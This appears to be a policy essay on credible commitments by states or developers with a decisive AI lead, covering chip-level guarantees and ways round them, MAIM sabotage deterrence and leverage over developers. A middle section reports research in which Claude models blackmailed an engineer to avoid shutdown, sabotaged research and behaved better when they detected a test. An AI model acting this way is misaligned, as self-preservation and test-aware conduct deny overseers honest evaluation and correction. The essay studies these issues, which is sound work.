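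In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure other countries if it alone had AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. One of their suggestions is to write respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter, so the specifications would only extend that promise to AI systems.

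Patell and Guest think the sentence would give some sign of American intentions even if officials could easily delete it. A much more ambitious version would guarantee that every American AI system refuses to help destroy another state. They call this a foreclosure guarantee, meaning a step that makes the feared act extremely difficult or impossible. They doubt that anyone can yet provide one, partly because developers can't make models follow their specifications reliably. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can also cheaply retrain it to stop refusing.

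### Putting the lock in the chip

Advanced models need large numbers of specialized chips, so some researchers would use the chips themselves to enforce rules on AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a second, smaller processor, called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could enforce a rule such as a limit on how much computing anyone may use to train a model.

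1. Each guarantee processor records how much computing its chip contributes and signs a receipt with a secret key.
2. The processors combine their receipts into a total for the whole model.
3. If the next step would take the total over the limit, they block it.
4. If someone tries to open the case, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the key. It can also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

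Outsiders can check the signatures without seeing the model's design. They might receive only the statement that its training stayed below the limit.

Receipts can also help show that something didn't happen. If a data centre can do 1,000 units of computing in a month, and its receipts show 920 units of permitted work and 80 of idle time, it had no capacity left for a forbidden job.

The owner could use the same equipment to make what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. He chooses a rule and a period, and even he can't remove the rule until the period ends. Other people can verify that he has done this. Two states could each agree to lock their chips if the other does, but one has to go first, which was the problem that divided Baruch and Gromyko. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the states take turns locking a few chips at a time, much as Schelling's two donors gave to the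 Red Cross in instalments.

They also suggest renewing each commitment well before it expires. If two states lock their chips for two years and renew every year, each always has at least a year's warning that the other plans to stop, though the warning helps only a state that can use that year to respond.

In a stricter version, several states would have to sign any change to the rules, so even a very powerful state could not lift them alone. The owner could then no longer release itself from the rules, a power that Hobbes thought made self-binding impossible.

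Much of the necessary technology did not exist when Petrie and colleagues published the proposal in April 2025. Some chips could already encrypt data while working on it and prove how their owner had configured them. But a case that could resist tampering by a determined government, and ways to check complicated claims across thousands of chips, might take several years to develop. States would also have to trust the factories that made the parts. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to need occasional visits from inspectors and doubt that these versions could restrict the content of future rule updates.

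Chips may never be able to enforce some promises, because the same computation can help someone find a flaw in a bank's software whether they want to repair it or rob the bank. A rule about the amount of computing is much easier to check than a rule against attacking a neighbour.

### How the owner could get out

As with the automatic gate on the river, the strength of the lock matters less than the cheapest way round it.

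| Way out | What might block it | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Keep its weights encrypted on locked chips | Someone has to control the chips' rules |
| Make ordinary chips | Monitor the factories | Inspectors can report a breach but may be unable to stop it |
| Keep a secret system | Track chips and search for hidden data centres | States have to reveal a great deal about their computing |
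| Have a permitted model build an unrestricted one | Require each model to pass on the rule | Later models may lose it |
| Turn a permitted invention into a weapon | Forbid research with military uses | This would also block useful science |

Petrie and colleagues accept that any state able to make chips could gradually leave an agreement by making ordinary ones. In their simple model, the agreement would still hold if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed, the race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement.

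A rough calculation gives much the same answer. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 to the state, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. With a 75% chance of winning and a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1, so the state gains almost nothing by doing it. If the state is so far ahead that its chance of winning is 95%, breaking the agreement is worth almost 1.3, and the same chips no longer hold it to the agreement.

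The problem of successors is harder to see from outside. AI systems already help develop new ones, so a model that would never attack another country might help build one that would. Patell and Guest suggest that each model could refuse to work on a successor unless it will have the same restriction. But even a small chance of failure adds up over generations. If the restriction has a 95% chance of surviving each new generation, it has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. For a 90% chance of surviving ten, it needs about a 99% chance each time.

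A restriction that did survive all those generations might be dangerous in another way. Developers need to be able to change a model's goals when they discover a mistake, and Patell and Guest point out that this mechanism is designed to remove that ability. Someone could also use it to make bad principles permanent. Giving the restriction a fixed term would limit how long a mistake could last, but the promise would expire at the same time.

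I think it would be better to give the keys to the states that received the promise. They could agree to correct an error, as a creditor can forgive a debt. But they might refuse to correct one that hurt only the promiser, or charge for their consent, as the third party in Schelling's house purchase might.

### Whether trained values carry over

Even if nobody tampers with a model, a promise that depends on its values is reliable only if the model behaves well in situations its developers never tested. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this problem after finding that Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did terrible things in invented dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' training in good conduct had consisted of conversations, which worked well enough when the models were only conversing but not when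 they could act on their own.

The researchers gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
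| Almost three times as many of those | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% or less |

The last result is the most encouraging, because giving someone advice is quite unlike facing the dilemma oneself. The training also used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the row above, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

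Training on dilemmas like those in the test was less reliable, because it reduced misbehaviour in the test without improving behaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Some models also behave better when they detect a test. A foreign inspector who saw a model refuse a hundred forbidden orders could therefore learn very little about whether it would refuse the next one, especially if the owner had guessed which orders the inspector would try.

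These experiments also don't show how long good values last when an owner wants to remove them. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements survived the later stages of their own training, but that training was meant to keep Claude well behaved. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which describes using AI agents to correct models' misconduct, notes that the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A state that wanted a law-abiding model to carry out illegal orders could train it for as long as the state liked.

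### Who is holding the promiser?

An AI system that refuses an order has something like the conscience that Frank thought could make a promise credible, but its owner may have no conscience himself. For him, the system is more like Ulysses' crew. Ulysses couldn't rewrite his sailors' minds, but an owner who has the system's weights can retrain it and give the order again. As long as he can do that cheaply and in secret, he is still relying on his own resolve.

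If foreign governments hold the keys to the chips, they are the enforcers and the chips are their tools. The arrangement lasts only while they can detect and punish an owner who starts making other chips. If nobody can lift the rule before a fixed date, the chip is an irrevocable mechanism, but it binds the owner only until the owner can replace it. A three-year lock binds a state for only one year if the state can build enough ordinary chips within that year. AI that speeds up engineering would shorten the time needed, most of all for the state with the best AI.

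These devices therefore can't permanently bind an actor that is stronger than everyone else and can make its own chips and models. They could bind a company much better, because a company usually buys its chips from someone else and is subject to a government. X and Y might well be able to make their deal.

They might also restrain a head of state who isn't yet that strong. If a law-following system refuses an illegal order, he has to ask engineers to retrain it, and they may refuse or warn someone. The delay could give courts, legislators and soldiers time to act. Once AI systems can do the retraining themselves, he may not need the engineers, and the check will work only if every system he could use also refuses to do the retraining.

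## A state or developer with a decisive lead in AI: which pledges could survive

Chip locks and AI systems that refuse illegal orders restrain their owner only until it can build replacements. A state far enough ahead in AI might escape most other restraints too. Strategists call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning its holder could impose its preferred outcome on all other states and keep doing so.

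*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a short lead in AI could become decisive. Once AI systems can do AI research, the leader's systems could improve so fast that they are far more capable than those of a rival a few months behind, which would still be at roughly human level. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the resulting military advantage would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons.

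The earlier promisers all depended on others. Philip II needed his bankers, and since 1945 the United States has needed allies, lenders and suppliers. A state with a decisive lead in AI might need nobody, and others could then rely on its promises only if it wanted to keep them. This creates a risk of war even before the state gains its lead, because other states may see the lead coming while they are still able to fight.

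### Fighting before the balance shifts

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how a coming change in power can cause a war between states that know everything about each other. War is destructive, so both states would always prefer some peaceful division of what they have to fighting. But a state that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise to respect that division afterwards, so its rival may attack first.

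Suppose two states share an income of 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, this year's income and all later income are worth 10 in total. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the income, and the winner would take the rest. One state is rising in power. It has a 40% chance of winning a war this year and will have a 90% chance next year.

1. War now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10, or 4.8, to the declining state and 3.2 to the rising one.
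2. Both would do better with a permanent peace that gave them 5.5 and 4.5.
3. From next year, however, the rising state could get 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72 a year, by fighting. It would never settle for less, which leaves at most 0.28 a year for its rival.
4. Even if the rising state gave up all of this year's income, the declining state would get only 1 now and 0.28 a year afterwards, worth about 3.5 in total.
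5. The declining state prefers 4.8 to 3.5, so it attacks.

To put this generally, write B for the value of all present and future income. Write M₁ and M₂ for what the rising and declining states could each secure by fighting now, and M₁′ for what the rising state could secure by fighting next year. War follows if

δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side measures the shift in power, which here is 0.9 × 7.2 − 3.2, or about 3.3. The right side is what a war would waste, which here is 2.

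| Rising state's chance of winning next year | Most its rival can get by waiting | What its rival gets by fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.4 | 4.8 | Peace |
| 70% | 5.0 | 4.8 | Peace, just |
| 90% | 3.5 | 4.8 | War |
| 100% | 2.8 | 4.8 | War |

The speed of the rise matters as much as its size. If the rise from 40% to 90% were spread over five years, at ten points a year, the shift in any one year would be at most 0.4, and the two states could adjust their terms each year without fighting. For very patient states, the condition for war becomes Δ(1−d) > d, where Δ is the sudden rise in the chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, a sudden rise of more than 25 points is enough to cause war.

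Powell developed this account partly because many theories explain war as a result of uncertainty, and those theories fit Britain in 1939 badly. The British had been unsure what Hitler wanted, and they became more willing to fight as they became more certain.

A nuclear war would destroy far more than a fifth, so states should tolerate a great deal to avoid one. But a decisive lead might let its holder take everything without much of a war. If the rising state in the example could do that from next year, waiting would be worth at most 1 to its rival. The rival would rather fight now even if war destroyed 80% of everything, because fighting would be worth 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the United States or China would start such a war, since both have nuclear weapons. It adds that they might still risk one, as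 the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself rapidly.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

To persuade a rival that it has no need to attack, the United States would need a promise that held even after the country had grown so strong that today's penalties for breaking it seemed trivial. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The promise would also have to hold if the government's goals changed, either because new people took office or because power changed the people already there. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In game theory, a player's "type" is what it privately wants.

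In one model, a leader that may be restrained or aggressive first signals restraint. Its rival, which can't tell which kind of leader it faces, then decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, the leader gains a decisive lead and chooses whether to use it against the rival. Suppose each side would lose 30 in an early war. If the leader later used its lead, the rival would lose 300, while the leader would gain 100 if aggressive and nothing if restrained.

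| Kind of cost | When the leader bears it | Does it protect the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands, such as a public promise | Only if it breaks its word | Yes, if the penalty is at least 100 |
| Sunk cost, such as money spent on a show of goodwill | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment cost, such as the upkeep of a foreign base | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its word | Yes, if the deposit is at least 100 |

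Sunk costs fail as a signal because an aggressive leader gains more from appearing harmless than a restrained one does. A restrained leader would spend up to 30 to avoid an early war. An aggressive one would spend up to 130, since it would avoid the same war and then take 100 from its rival. Either would spend 25, so the rival learns nothing from seeing a leader do so. Instalments fail for the same reason.

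A penalty of 100 would stop both kinds of leader from breaking the promise, so the rival would not need to know which kind it faced. This is Hobbes's punishment test again, with a certain penalty. An even larger penalty could reveal an aggressive leader, but only if that leader was so afraid of leaving its lead unused that it would fight at once rather than accept the penalty.

It is hard to find anyone who would penalize a state with a decisive lead for breaking a promise. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if their own country gained. Foreign governments usually punish promise-breakers in later dealings, but the leading state might no longer need those dealings. And if AI made its economy ten times as large, a fine that would be painful today might hardly matter.

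The leader could also have less to gain from conquest. A country growing rich from AI may have little use for a neighbour's land, and Patell and Guest think it would lose the chance to be admired if it ruled as a tyrant. A promise to leave other states alone might therefore survive even if a promise to give them half of the new wealth would not. But a leader may also attack because it fears that others will catch up and attack it, and wealth does little to reduce that fear.

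If the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive leader, the rival has to rely on the leader staying restrained. In the model, the rival refrains from starting an early war only if the chance of the leader turning aggressive is no greater than the rival's loss from an early war divided by its loss if the leader does turn aggressive. With these numbers, the limit is 30/300, or 10%. If a restrained government has a 3% chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative risk passes 10% in the fourth year, within a single four-year presidential term.

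Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over the use of force, so that a new president couldn't act alone. Such a measure would need careful wording. A 2014 bill, which never became law, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but machines might win a war without meeting either condition.

### Deposits, shields and automatic losses

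A deposit doesn't depend on anyone's anger after the promise is broken. Patell and Guest consider an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the depositor keeps its word. If the third party had to return it on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to break its promise. They therefore suggest that the United States deposit a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet indefinitely. If the United States attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

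The deposit would have to remain large compared with what the leader had at home. Suppose a state keeps half its chips abroad and then doubles its domestic stock every year. After three years the deposit is only a ninth of its chips, and losing it would do the state little harm. The state could add to the deposit as its economy grew, or deposit things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. The state might also take the deposit back by force. The host could reduce that danger by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so that the leader would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time.

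Weapons that can only defend would remove their owner's option of attacking. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed such "active shields", which would fire only after detecting an enemy attack. Other countries would need to check that the restriction was real and that these weapons made up most of the arsenal. The sensors would also have to be very hard to fool. The owner could fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and an enemy could jam the sensors to keep the weapons locked. Each government would probably argue for sensors that it secretly knew how to fool.

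A narrower rule, such as a missile that switches itself off over a particular country, would be easier to enforce because it depends only on the missile's location. Governments already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons to stop rogue officers from firing them, but these locks don't restrain the governments themselves, because they hold the codes.

A pledge could also be backed by a loss that follows automatically if it is broken. If sensors detected that the United States had struck first, a switch might cut the power to its military data centres. The nearest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If one party reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no ally of Iran could protect it with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned the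 next month, but Russia and China refused to recognize them. A power switch would work without other states' recognition, but the country might still build a second power supply, and an enemy might use forged evidence to trigger the switch when the country had attacked nobody.

A state could also build new weapons or AI systems outside any of these arrangements. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they don't claim that it should.

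### When partial assurance is enough

These measures look weakest against a rival that is sure of three things: that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will gain a lasting one, and that the United States will then abuse it. A rival that doubts any of these needs less reassurance, since it will attack only if it believes all three. The table multiplies invented estimates of the three probabilities and keeps the earlier limit of 10%.

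| Rival's view | Lead is possible | US gets one that lasts | US abuses it | Overall risk | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain of a lead | 95% | 95% | 40% | 36% | Yes |
| Worried | 60% | 70% | 40% | 17% | Yes |
| Worried, but partly reassured | 60% | 70% | 20% | 8% | No |
| Doubtful | 30% | 50% | 40% | 6% | No |

The worried rival holds back once the United States has halved that rival's fear of abuse. Measures such as regular talks, officials known for restraint and public limits on military AI might together achieve that, even if each is inadequate alone. The rival that is nearly certain of a US lead would hold back only if its estimate of the chance of abuse fell from 40% to about 11%. If the lead is temporary, the promise only has to last until others catch up.

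This is the most hopeful part of Patell and Guest's argument, and it seems right for the present. It becomes less reassuring if the leader's AI keeps pulling ahead, because rivals would become more confident that a lasting lead is possible. The leader would then have to make stronger promises while having less need to make them.

### Could anyone get that far ahead?

The political scientist James Fearon gives several good reasons to doubt it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy or block nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons on the first attempt, and it could not rehearse the attack under real conditions. If the rival had 200 warheads and the attacker had a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, the chance of stopping them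 all would be only about 13%.

The rival would also have time to respond. It could disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, add decoys or move its missiles at random. If missile defences became nearly perfect, Fearon thinks the rival might smuggle small nuclear bombs into the other country in advance, along the routes that drug traffickers use. These responses don't depend on AI developing slowly, and a state without advanced AI could use many of them. But Fearon accepts he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

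Keeping a lead may also be hard. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that advancing AI is harder than catching up, since followers can learn from the leader's models, and that a state falling behind could resort to sabotage or bombing. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares the competition to a marathon as well as a sprint. A country that came second in building advanced AI could still overtake the winner if it coped better with accidents and misuse.

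These arguments make a permanent lead over a nuclear power look unlikely, though they don't rule one out. They apply much less to countries without nuclear weapons, which a leader might dominate without facing nuclear retaliation. Nuclear weapons also wouldn't enforce every promise, because a threat to use them over a broken trade agreement would be hard to believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, warns that a government could attack because it believes a disarming strike would work, even if one is technically impossible.

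### Keeping everyone within reach

If a decisive lead would free its holder from every promise, states could try to prevent anyone from gaining one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each great power threatens to sabotage any rival project that might lead to dominance. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. They regard MAIM as the default, because data centres are vulnerable and no great power would let another prepare to dominate it without responding. To keep the peace, they recommend that states explain in advance what would provoke each step, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections.

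Under this arrangement, every state would remain open to punishment, so ordinary promises between states could still work. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises several objections.

- **The trigger is unclear.** Hendrycks has suggested acting when thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. But AI takes over that work gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act.
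- **The inspections come too late.** A state needs them to know when to attack, yet it is supposed to win them by threatening to attack.
- **Sabotage mostly delays.** Developers can go back to a saved copy of a damaged model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have hit.
- **The prize is too large.** A state that expects to gain permanent security, or to lose its independence, may accept a delay and carry on.

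*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) likewise argues that states would struggle to track one another's progress. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into a stable system.

The objection about delay may be weaker than it looks, because merely slowing the leader could help. In Powell's model, a rise in power that leads to war when it takes one year leads to peace when it takes five. But the sabotage might itself start the war. Powell shows that an advantage from striking first has the same effect as a coming shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike. If sabotage works best by surprise, both sides have a reason to begin early.

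Mutual sabotage also requires data centres to remain easy to attack. A developer that made its models safe from foreign hackers, as Anthropic once promised to do for its most dangerous ones, would make it harder for other states to restrain its country. MIRI's essay proposes acting much earlier, when a state builds advanced chip factories or gathers very large numbers of chips in one place. Outsiders could detect this construction or stockpiling more easily, but everyone would have to wait longer for the benefits of AI.

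Other strategists would rely less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against new AI weapons, so that no rival could gain much by attacking. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines similar preparations with mutual restraint and assurances. A country that could withstand an attack would have less reason to fear a rival's lead, and so less need to trust the rival's promises.

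### A developer that outgrows its enforcers

Companies in the United States are building the most advanced AI, and several have promised to share its benefits or to stop if it becomes dangerous. For now, many people can make a developer regret breaking such a promise.

| Who | What they can do now | What would end their hold |
|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers | Stop deliveries | The developer has enough chips, or can make its own |
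| Power companies | Cut off the electricity | It owns its power stations and their fuel |
| Staff | Resign, refuse or warn others | AI systems do their jobs |
| Customers | Buy from someone else | It has no close competitor, or earns enough by using its AI itself |
| Courts | Fine it, seize its property or jail its managers | Officials stop enforcing their orders, or its property is out of reach |
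| Police and soldiers | Take over its data centres | It can defend them, or the forces depend on its AI |

A leading developer's employees may be the first to lose their leverage over it. OpenAI couldn't do without the employees who demanded Altman's return in 2023. A company whose AI did most of the research could dismiss such employees, and it would also lose the people best placed to notice and report a broken promise.

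Stopping chip deliveries works slowly. Suppliers therefore have less power over a developer than one might expect from the high concentration of advanced chip supply that Hendrycks and colleagues observe. Suppose a developer has four times as much computing as its nearest rival, and the rival doubles its own every year. If the supplier cut the developer off today, the rival would need two years to draw level. That would be a serious threat to a company that plans ten years ahead, but would do little to deter one that expects a decisive lead within six months. Cutting the electricity would stop the work within minutes, or within days if the company had its own generators.

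Miles Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, suggests that chips could carry remote off-switches for use after a confirmed breach of agreed safety standards. Suppliers or governments could then disable chips that had already been delivered. The switch would have to work on most of the developer's chips, and the developer would have to have no way to remove it or replace the chips first.

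A company that no longer feared its staff, suppliers or customers would still face a government with an army. Data centres are large and need a great deal of power, and soldiers could occupy one without understanding the technology inside. So a developer probably couldn't become more powerful than its own government by itself unless it advanced very quickly or in secret. Governments would also have strong reasons to intervene first, since a company able to impose its will on every other country could do the same to them.

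The government might instead come to depend on the developer. Hegseth gave the American military six months to stop using Claude, which suggests that a sudden break would have been awkward. If a developer's systems directed the army's drones and ran its supply lines, a president who ordered troops into the company's data centres might have to rely on those systems to get them there. Officials could reduce this danger by keeping some forces that can operate without the company's AI.

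A developer could also ally itself with a head of state, supplying AI to replace his soldiers and officials in return for protection from courts and regulators. Each would then have leverage over the other, so they might keep their promises to each other for a long time, but the public would have no such leverage over either.

A developer's pledges would fail at different times. A promise to give the public a tenth of its profits could last as long as a court could still seize its property, even if its staff and customers had lost all influence. A promise to stop training a dangerous model needs someone who can detect the training and halt it within days, because a lawsuit would be too slow. To make that promise believable, the company could give an outside body the power to cut the electricity to its data centres. It would have a reason to make this concession while it still needed permits,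 chips and investors. It would also have to let the body check that it had no other data centres, and the body would need a government willing to send in the police if the company refused entry.
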